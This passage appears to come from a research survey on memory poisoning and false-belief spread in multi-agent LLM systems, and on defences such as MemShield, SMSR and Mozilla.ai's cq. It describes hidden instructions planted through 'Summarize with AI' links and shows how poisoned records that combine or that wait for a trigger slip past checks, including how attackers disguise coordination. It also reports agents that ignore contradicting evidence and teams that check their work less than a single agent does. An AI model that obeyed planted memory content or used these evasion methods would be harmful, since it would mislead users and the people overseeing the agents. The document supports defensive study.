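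Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm and applied three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure. No human investigators took part. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. In their abstract, they state that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases, which is true only of the first method.

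The 64 cases also included no failures that were the model's fault, so a method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%. The test therefore shows that these methods can miss a poisoned memory, but not how well any of them separates the two causes. The team constructed all the cases, used fairly small open models, and relied on gpt-oss-20b both to generate many of the documents and to act as the main agent. The reliance on one model is the least serious of these limits, because the documents also worked on four others.

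The researchers also argue mathematically that any set of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could have come from a badly trained model with a clean memory, so an investigator with only the logs can't tell the two apart. This argument depends on what the logs leave out. A record of who uploaded each retrieved document, for example, would give the investigator somewhere to start. Even without that record, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning often provided a clue, citing the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases.

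### Cases in deployed products

Companies have already tried to plant content in the memories of commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons sent the visitor's assistant a request for a summary and a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different instructions of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, including a security vendor and companies in health and finance.

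These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many assistants saved the instructions or how many users received biased advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in the company's own assistant, Copilot. The 31 companies were doing the poisoning, so Ahad and colleagues misread this evidence when they present them as stuck in a cycle of retraining poisoned agents.

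Most of these instructions concerned a source's credibility, so the stored entry works like a trust score that the source has set for itself. An assistant that accepts one may give extra weight to everything it later reads on that site, which Microsoft points out could include comments left by strangers.

The other known cases are mainly demonstrations by security researchers. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco compromised the memory of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*. The compromise lasted across projects, sessions and computer restarts until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.50. Ahad and colleagues mention a similar demonstration by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 against agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

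In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a scenario from the security company Forcepoint that is closer to false world knowledge. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, stores hidden text from the page as a "fact", and retrieves and trusts it weeks later in unrelated tasks. TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated this kind of poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

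In the Microsoft and Claude Code cases, the memory served one person or one developer's computer. A false entry in such memory can mislead the same user many times, but it reaches other people's agents only if they share that memory.

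## Do language-model agents check what other agents tell them?

Language-model agents sometimes check what other agents tell them, but in tests they often build on a false claim without questioning it. Suppose a planning agent tells a booking agent that Canal Bridge is closed, but the booking agent's own search results include a timetable showing buses crossing it. The booking agent may overlook the contradiction, notice it but defer to the planner, or do nothing because it assumes another agent has checked. The booking is wrong in every case, but the remedies differ. Pointing out the timetable would help an agent that overlooked the contradiction, but not one that noticed it and deferred.

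### Repetition and silent reliance

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far a planted falsehood spreads through a team of two to six agents. Its 900 tasks come from software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems, and 226 of them test false beliefs. In these, the researchers put a false statement into one agent's context, the text it works from. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judges whether each later response from the other agents treats the statement as true, and the score is the share of responses that do.

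An agent can adopt the falsehood without stating it. In one task, the false statement was that two programs communicate on port 8080. An agent planning firewall rules asked whether the traffic on that port went both ways. This counts as adoption because the agent assumed the programs used that port. Reporting that another agent made the claim doesn't count, nor does asking for proof before acting. Even people find this distinction difficult. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of 45 responses, and they disagreed on the port example.

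The table shows the average share of responses that adopted the false statement.

| Model | All teams | One-way chain | Branching tree | Converging branches | Everyone connected | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 17.7% | 18.5% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.7% | 16.7% | 18.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.0% | 24.1% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% | 19.2% |
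| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 55.9% | 33.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 37.7% |

Llama was clearly the most susceptible, and the other three did not differ reliably from one another. In at least half of the tasks with those three, no response adopted the falsehood, so their averages come from the minority of tasks where it spread.

Every model scored lowest in converging teams, where several branches report to one agent. But the effect of team structure was statistically reliable only for Llama, and the researchers wrote each task for one structure, so the tasks differed along with the structures. The merging agent may also drop claims that only one branch reports, whether true or false. In a separate test, teams had to pass on an important identifier. With GPT 4.1 mini, it travelled 76% of the way through chains on average, but only 49% of the way through converging teams. The paper's main finding, that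 team structure explains 7–40% of the variation, is about these identifiers, not false beliefs.

The plausibility of the falsehood mattered more. In another test, Llama's responses adopted the falsehood 40% of the time when it was least plausible and 81% of the time when it was most plausible. This may help explain why the official-looking notice in *From Spark to Fire* reached nearly every agent. All four models are small by current standards. The score also doesn't show whether an agent overlooked a contradiction or had nothing to compare the claim with.

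### Contradictions that agents left unused

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) looked directly for such contradictions in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. It traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it.

The errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused the wrong information at a median of five recorded points before the run produced a wrong final output or ended.

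In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For instance, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

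Contradicting evidence was most common in Magentic-One, a team led by a coordinating agent, where it appeared in 90% of the 29 runs. The paper's text describes this evidence as unused, but its table counts all the contradicting evidence present, whether or not the agents used it, so the unused share may be slightly lower.

The symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with 5 steps after a fabrication. The symptom is the failure itself, so the shorter gap doesn't mean that agents caught fabrications sooner. The comparison also rests on only 10 misread observations and 25 fabrications. About 23 of the fabrications came from CaptainAgent, a system whose runs are much shorter than Magentic-One's, so run length could explain the difference.

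An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but in only three of these did the flag come from an agent other than the one that had erred or its coordinator. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the wrong information. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

These results can't show how often teams catch errors, because the study included only failed runs. Suppose teams make 1,000 serious errors and correct 900 of them. A collection of failed runs would contain only the other 100, making the teams look unable to correct errors. Even these failed runs contain signs of successful repairs. In 11 of them, the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive came before the step that the study identified as the origin. In most of these, the agents had repaired the earlier error,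 and a different one caused the failure.

The sample combined 20 runs chosen to cover a range of lengths with the first batches the team completed, and it left out seven very long runs, so it was not random either. A Claude model read and labelled every run, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators.

### Deferring to the group

An agent that has the right answer may drop it when others disagree. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, put 2,500 questions to four small models, showed them answers from six simulated peers, and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the correction rate for wrong answers from 32.7% to 51.5%.

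The comparison probably exaggerates this asymmetry. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already the most common one in the baseline. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped.

The models also behaved in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected only 5.0%. Qwen seems to have copied the group and Gemma seems to have mostly ignored it, with neither apparently doing much checking.

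Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less deference in a different set of 12 models. When seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if told to reason first. The large gap between the two studies suggests that deference depends heavily on the model, task and wording, so neither rate should be taken as typical.

Soffer and colleagues also tested whether a single peer who gave the correct answer would help models resist a false majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally made almost no difference when it was labelled as a member of the same group as the majority. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to another, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% without an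 ally. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, a correct warning from an agent labelled as an outsider could make the false majority more persuasive.

Deference can also hide how many agents disagree. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a position, but many went along with it in conversation. When the researchers later asked the agents privately what share of the group opposed it, their estimates were 14 to 38 percentage points too low. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) is named for public agreement that the agents' private judgements don't support. Its benchmark records each agent's decision before the agent sees any others. Designers can use the same method to check whether agreement in a fleet is real.

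### Assuming that someone else has checked

Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less when others could also act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar pattern in teams of Claude models. Nobody planted a false report in these tests, so the results show whether teams check their work, but not whether they detect poisoning.

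In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers who could not message one another.

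A model's ability did not predict how well its teams would do. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

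Another Claude model searched the records of each run for signs of checking. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to find that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. Across all models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

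For a team to check less often than one agent, each member has to be much less likely to check than it would be alone. For example, if a lone agent tests the finished program 80% of the time, a team of nine agents that decide independently would test it less often only if each member's chance of testing fell below about 16%.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap:

- Review of each programmer's work did not, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, another programmer or the manager. Instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system did not make review reliable.
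- Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not.
- Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not.
- A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but it was unreliable in the news task.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task, it brought them within a few points, except for teams using Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

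Either measure alone helped less consistently. The safety lead made agents test and repair the program more often. The document did not, but it seems to have helped by making their decisions more cautious. A similar combination worked best in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

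A checker is of little use if it would have made the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that doesn't make a second opinion more useful. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

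Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same items provided only about as much independent information as 2.2 votes, by the same formula that reduced ten correlated sensors to about two. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

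Using models from different developers may seem the obvious solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much it can help. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

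If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, the figure is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. In this example, making the models moderately more accurate helps more than making their errors moderately less correlated.

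The measured correlations averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The benefit of mixing families was small. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Both methods measure the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, so the figures may not apply exactly to agents that exchange messages.

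### When teams do correct errors

Some teams of agents correct false claims well. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), three agents answered hard maths questions, then revised their answers after reading one another's. In one set of tests, all three ran Llama-3.1-70B, and one was told to argue for a wrong answer. When both honest agents first answered correctly, at least one of them ended up wrong 31% of the time. This fell to 6% when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced one of the honest Llama agents. The same change also helped when the other agents ran GPT-4.1.

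The new model also helped when every agent was honest. Final accuracy rose from 42% to 71%, although the higher figure probably includes the new model's own answers. The paper emphasises that the share of answer changes ending in a wrong answer fell from 89% to 35%. This share fell because changes from wrong to right rose from 1% to 27% of all opportunities to revise, while harmful changes rose only slightly, from 11% to 15%. When the new model argued for wrong answers instead, final accuracy fell to 22%.

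The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a better one, and gpt-oss-120b is probably stronger at maths than Llama-3.1-70B. Other results suggest that ability matters more than diversity. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a mixed team of Qwen and Llama models got 33.7% of hard arithmetic problems right after debate, compared with 58.8% for a team of only Qwen models. In a pilot study reported in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a team improved when the stronger model verified the weaker one's plan and got worse when the two models swapped roles. There was no gain when one model filled all three roles.

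Copies of one model can still correct some errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) deliberately introduced errors into teams whose agents generally ran the same model. It then told agents to challenge one another's results and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. In one system, the two changes recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. Because the errors were introduced deliberately, the inspector had no particular tendency to make them. Copies of a model would probably find it harder to catch a mistake that the model tends to make.

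Results are less consistent when agents check claims against documents. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) compared a single agent with a panel of three agents running the same model on six sets of claims. The panel was reliably better on two, reliably worse on one, and not clearly different on three. The single agent ran a different version of the model, so debate may not have caused these differences. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) cites evidence that much of debate's apparent benefit comes from generating more answers, which doesn't require agents to talk to each other.

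The clearest successes involved problems an agent could solve itself. A model that is good at maths can reject a false answer by redoing the calculation, but it can't work out whether Canal Bridge is open. Claude Opus 5 had the same difficulty with lone false entries in Li and colleagues' tests of shared memory. To correct such a claim, an agent needs separate evidence, such as a timetable or a camera on the bridge, and a reason to look at it.

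## How can a shared memory be protected?

A false entry in a shared memory can read exactly like a true one, so protecting the memory depends on evidence from outside the text. People or software can check for that evidence before an agent saves an entry, before the entry reaches a wider audience, when a search returns it, and before an agent takes a consequential action based on it. Checking early can keep a false entry from every later reader, but there is little to judge the entry by before anyone has used it. Later checks can take the planned action into account, though they have to be repeated each time an agent uses the entry.

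### A false tip about payments

Mozilla.ai, an AI company from the group behind the Firefox browser, has designed a shared memory called cq for agents that write software. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) set out the full design in March. Agents would record what they learn in short entries, each with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. The entries would be stored in three tiers: a local store for one agent or its user, an organisational store for one company's agents, and a public commons that any agent can search.

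Suppose an agent is testing a payments service. A request times out, the agent sends it again, and the test account shows a single payment. The agent records a tip: "If a payment request times out, send it again. The service ignores duplicates." The live system doesn't ignore duplicates, so following the tip there charges the customer twice. This tip is an honest mistake, but an attacker could plant the same one.

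### Before an agent saves the entry

In Wilson's design, before a new entry enters even the local store, automated filters check it for harmful content, hidden instructions, bias towards a vendor and personal data. The payments tip contains none of these, so it would pass. Its wording doesn't show that the agent saw only a test account.

Other systems also compare a new entry with what the memory already holds. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 1,227 cases and ten language models. It distinguishes three kinds of false content. The simplest is a single record that is plainly false or harmful. The second is a set of records that look harmless individually and mislead only in combination. For example, one note might correctly say that version 4 of the payments service ignores duplicates, while another falsely says that the company's live system runs version 4.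 Together they imply that it is safe to send a payment twice, though neither note mentions doing so. The third is a record that has no effect until a certain situation arises, like the payments tip, which does nothing until a request times out.

The table shows how often the false content changed the agent's answer in the intended way, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single false record | Records that combine | Record that waits for a situation |
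|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge before writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Weighting by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the harm from single records but only 56% of the harm from records that combine. Gao and colleagues explain that a check on one record at a time cannot detect harm that arises only when an agent reads several together. They confirmed this by removing records from the agent's input and measuring how much the answer changed. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from removing each of two records, and Δ₁₂ is the change from removing both, the interaction is

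Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

If the agent needs both version notes to reach the wrong conclusion, removing either one corrects the error. With a full correction scored as 1, Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the notes were copies of each other, removing one would change nothing, and Ω would be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The measured average Ω for combining records was 0.18.

That explanation fits delayed records less well. The language-model judge prevented 75% of the harm from them, compared with 73% for single records. A delayed record often states its instruction openly, which may be why a judge can recognise it before the triggering situation arises.

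Most of these defences lowered accuracy by less than two points on tasks with a clean memory. One exception was a standard filter for improbable wording, which cut accuracy from 94% to 61% and still let most of the false content take effect.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured more directly how often defences block legitimate messages, by running them on ordinary conversations with no attack. A language-model check on each message before saving blocked 9 of 2,250 messages, the same three in each of three runs. A filter for eight suspicious phrasings blocked nothing. A rule that admitted only what the user had said also blocked nothing, because the test data treated every message as the user's. In a fleet, most knowledge comes from tools, web pages and other agents, so that rule would block most of what is worth sharing.

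A milder approach is to admit outside content with a label. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attaching a source, version, sensitivity and time to each memory unit when it is written. Later checks can use this label, though it doesn't make the entry true. If the payments tip were labeled "seen once, on a test account", a reader could better judge how much to trust it.

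### Before the entry reaches other people's agents

Wilson requires a person to approve an entry's move to a higher tier, called "graduation". A company's entries go through its own reviewers before reaching the reviewers of the public commons. Individuals can nominate entries for the commons directly, and these go through automated filters and a lighter community review. Reviewers may not approve their own entries.

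The payments tip has a fair chance of passing review because it is short, useful and plausible. Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct but cannot verify the observation behind it, because they can't reproduce the conditions the agent worked in. Preparing the tip for the commons could even make it more misleading, since the agent is meant to remove company-specific details and might well remove "on our test account".

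Human review also limits how much a fleet can learn. Wilson suggests showing reviewers two or three candidates at a time and giving experienced contributors more responsibility, but this may not work for millions of entries. A true tip about a rarely used service may wait a long time for someone qualified to judge it.

The design therefore also relies on agents to confirm entries or flag them as wrong after trying them. Confirmations raise the entry's confidence and its contributor's reputation. An entry that nobody confirms for 90 days starts to lose confidence. Wilson wants confirmations from varied sources, and notes that three agents from three organisations may be better evidence than 800 agents from two.

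Some related systems ask contributors to put up money that they lose if an entry proves bad. Wilson warns that a wealthy company could treat the losses as an advertising cost and fill the commons with advice to use its own products, a risk the proposal calls "pay to pollute". Wilson suggests giving money less weight than independent confirmation and human review, flagging anyone who contributes a disproportionate share in one field, and making new claims expensive but confirmations cheap. The last remedy would also make false confirmations cheap, so a company with enough money could pay for one new claim and then have agents in many apparently separate organisations confirm it.

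### Forty confirmations of the same mistake

Even when no confirmations are faked, an entry's popularity can be very weak evidence that it is true. Suppose forty agents follow the payments tip, finish their tasks without an error message, and then confirm the tip. Most of them never had a timeout, so they never tested it. The rest may have sent a duplicate payment without noticing, because the second charge appears only on the customer's statement.

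Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. If an agent would finish without a visible problem 99% of the time when the tip is true and 95% of the time when it is false, one confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Forty independent confirmations would multiply the odds that the tip is true by only about 5. Suppose instead that one agent checks a real customer's statement after a repeated request. If it would find a single charge 99% of the time when the tip is true and 5% of the time when it is false, its confirmation multiplies the odds by about 20.

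The forty confirmations are worth even less if they are not independent:

- Agents that run the same model may misread the payment service's documentation in the same way.
- Agents with the same owner may use a software library that removes duplicate requests before they reach the service. They would all see a single charge even though the tip is false for everyone else.
- Agents that have only read the entry, and confirm it because it matches what is in their memory, add no observation at all.

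Wilson proposes counting organisations separately, which mainly helps when the confirming agents share an owner. Two companies can still use the same model or library, or have copied the tip from the same place. Wilson's entry format records how many agents and organisations have confirmed an entry, but it has no field for which model each agent ran, what the agent observed, or whether it had read the entry before confirming it. Software agents also have no counterpart to the physical meetings that a co-location graph uses to tell real phones from invented ones.

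The design could also add to the double counting. Reviewers may merge similar nominations from several organisations into one general entry, with all of them recorded as contributors. That record is valuable if each organisation discovered the problem itself. But if three companies nominated their own versions of the payments tip after reading it in the same forum, a single observation from a test account would enter the commons as the finding of three organisations.

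### What cq actually does

Much of this design had not been built when Wilson described it. Mozilla.ai's launch post, *cq*, described a first version with a local store, a store for teams and a screen for human review. An outside review, also titled *cq*, found that the public commons, the verified identities, the filters and the fuller trust model were still only planned.

The later release, which Mozilla.ai announced in *cq exchange*, put the store on Mozilla.ai's servers. Users sign in with a GitHub or Google account and get a private space for their agents' entries, which they can accept or reject in a browser. Any agent can now search the public commons, but only Mozilla.ai adds entries to it. When it announced the release, the company was still building separate spaces for organisations and a way for outsiders to nominate entries.

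The payments tip could therefore mislead all of one user's agents, but it could reach the commons only if Mozilla.ai's own staff added it. This restriction protects the commons from outsiders better than reputation scores would. However, it also keeps out what other people's agents have learned, and the commons was meant to share that knowledge. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that its staff alone cannot keep the collection relevant. Confirmation by varied sources, reputation and the remedies for "pay to pollute" remain untested in a public commons that accepts outside entries.

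### When a search returns the entry

A check at retrieval can catch entries that passed earlier checks. In Wilson's design, filters at this stage can flag entries that are disputed, close to expiry or low in confidence. But the payments tip would have high confidence by now, and each careless confirmation would restart its 90 days.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a screen that uses a language model to check each retrieved memory against the current request and the memory's source. If a memory contains an instruction, the screen keeps it only if the source is trusted. This would stop many planted instructions, but not a mistake by a trusted agent.

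Screening at retrieval can also discard good entries for no clear reason. In Bhowmik's tests without an attack, a language model judged each retrieved memory separately and dropped 2.2% of them, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 dropped memories found only two whose content gave a reason to drop them. The model received a short extract without the conversation it came from, and could drop the same memory again for every new question.

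The drops had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the answers, perhaps because each search returned ten memories and others could fill the gap. An agent that depends on the only entry about a road has no other memories to use instead. The study also covered only five conversations, and the two language-model checks differed in their instructions as well as their timing, so the results don't establish that late checks are always worse. The checks needed little extra computation, with the retrieval check using 3% more tokens and the check before saving using 1.5% more.

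Early checks also save computation, because they run only once per entry. *MEMSAD* (2026), a defence that checks each new entry for anomalies before it is stored, takes about two milliseconds per entry and adds no time to later searches.

### Signs of coordination

A search returns several entries at once, so software at this stage can compare them. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) does this using only the entries' metadata. It calculates three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of entry pairs written close together in time, the overlap between writers, and the largest share of entries from one session or other context.

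In their example, a search returns four entries, three of them false. One account wrote the three false entries in the same session, within four seconds of each other, and the fourth comes from an older reference text. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time, which gives a timing score of 0.5. Two writers produced the four entries, so the writer overlap is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Three of the four entries share a session, which gives a session score of 0.75. A formula combines these three values into a score of 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.78.

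If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges the entries one by one. The researchers tested the method with four models, three search methods and four datasets. On average, it detected 99% of the coordinated attacks, compared with 38% for the language-model judge alone. The metadata check alone also detected 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to detection in these tests.

MemShield addresses only attacks in which at least two of the returned entries are false and coordinated, so it does not cover a lone false entry such as the payments tip. Attackers can also hide the coordination. Detection fell to 73% when the false entries came from different writers, and to 47% when the attack disguised all three signs. Honest entries can look coordinated too. After a flood, one road crew might file ten true closures within a few minutes, which would raise the same numbers.

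Its mathematical guarantee concerns false alarms, not missed attacks. The researchers run the judge on N clean searches and set its threshold so that it should flag about a share α of them. The chance of flagging a new clean search is then at most

α + 1/(N + 1).

With α at 5% and N at 30, the bound is about 8.2%. It assumes that new clean searches resemble the calibration searches, which may not hold when a fleet moves to a new city or takes on a new kind of task. The bound is an average, so some settings can exceed it. It also covers only the judge, and the metadata check's threshold lets it flag roughly another 5% of clean searches.

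Deshmukh and Das say in the abstract of *MemShield* that the combined method stays within the 8.2% bound, but the average false alarm rate in the conference slides is 9.6%. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 settings.

The reported 67.8% reduction in judge calls probably would not hold in normal use either. The judge runs whenever the metadata check raises no alarm. Two thirds of the test searches contained an attack, which the metadata check usually caught first. If nearly all searches were clean, nearly all would go to the judge, and the reduction would shrink to about 5%.

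### A limit on how often one false entry can win

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a different guarantee, an upper limit on how often an attack succeeds. The method has two parts.

The first is an authentication code on every entry. When an agent writes to the memory through the proper route, a server calculates a code from the text, the session, the time and a secret key. Searches ignore any entry without a valid code. An attacker who can write directly to the database but doesn't have the key has essentially no chance of producing one. In the tests, this cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. The protection works only if the key stays secret and no legitimate route bypasses the server. As with signed messages between vehicles, an entry with a valid code can still be false.

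The second part deals with signed entries. A search returns 20 candidates, and the software draws five of them at random and asks the model to answer from those five. It does this five times and takes the most common verdict. If one of the 20 candidates is false, each draw has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of including it. The false answer needs at least three of the five draws, and the chance that three or more include the false entry is

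10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

This is the certified limit for one false entry. The limit rises to 40.2% for two false entries and 68.4% for three. In 450 trials with one false entry, the measured rate was 8.0%. Sharma did not test two or three false entries in a pool of 20.

The limit rests on several conditions:

- The operator knows the maximum number of false entries that can appear among the candidates. Every copy counts, including any that honest agents write after reading the first, as happened in MemoryDojo.
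- The pool really contains 20 entries. With ten genuine entries and one false one, the limit was 41.5% and the measured rate 37.8%.
- A false answer needs a true majority. The published procedure takes the most common of three possible verdicts (correct, malicious or neither), so a false answer could also win after a 2–2–1 split if the software breaks the tie in its favour.
- Something can sort the answers into those verdicts. In the tests each question had a known right answer and a known false one. A judge that already knew whether Canal Bridge was open would make the memory unnecessary.

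Sharma also argues that some record made when text is written to memory is essential, because an attacker can always find fluent text that passes a filter based only on content. This is persuasive for useful filters, but it isn't true of every filter, since one that rejected everything would let nothing through.

The method needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Accuracy could fall further on questions that depend on rare knowledge, because a true fact that appears in only one of the 20 candidates has a 10.4% chance of being in most of the draws, the same as a lone false one. Sharma also leaves to future work a case that matters for fleets, where one agent writes to another's memory.

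### Before an agent acts

The last opportunity is just before an action that is hard to undo. For the payments tip, it would be enough for the agent to check with the service whether the first payment went through before sending another. This takes one extra request and removes no knowledge from the memory. It works because the service has direct evidence and a repeated payment is easy to recognise as risky.

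Another check has the model answer once with its memory and once without, and use the answer without memory if the two disagree. In Sharma's comparison, a defence of this type reduced the success rate of one false entry to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for SMSR, but it comes with no guarantee. The questions were about an invented company's rules, which the model could not have known without its memory. A true rule would presumably have caused the same disagreement, so for local facts the check may protect the agent mainly by making it ignore its memory.

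### Auditing each change of belief

In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a check on every change to what an agent treats as true. By "belief" they mean a stored claim that guides action, and make no claim about the model's inner life. Each change goes through three steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model extracts the claim from a message, its supporting evidence and the change it would make to the stored beliefs.
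2. **Verify.** Software checks identities, times, signatures and where the evidence came from. If several sources go back to the same original, it treats them as one dependency.
3. **Commit.** The software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it, and records the reason.

A formula limits how far one message can move the strength of a belief:

B = η·Q·(1 − u)·(1 − r)

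Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η sets the scale. With η at 1, Q at 0.5, u at 0.6 and r at 0.25, the limit is 0.15. A message that would otherwise raise a belief from 0.3 to 0.9 could raise it only to 0.45. A separate check compares the total change over time with the total evidence, so that many small changes can't add up to one the limit would have blocked.

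Under the formula, the more uncertain an agent is, the less it may learn from a message, and at u = 1 it can't change its belief at all. This is odd because, under Bayes' rule, good evidence should usually change a belief more when the agent has no firm view.

Li and colleagues have tested the proposal in simulations and small prototypes. In the most relevant test, they gave an agent running GPT-4o-mini misleading updates over four rounds, including repeated claims from one source and gradual changes of meaning. With no defence, the agent made an unsafe change in 74 of 240 cases. A list of verified sources reduced this to 24. The full method reduced it to zero and still allowed all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared origins and accumulated change, the number returned to 74. They removed the two together, so the test can't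 show how much each contributed.

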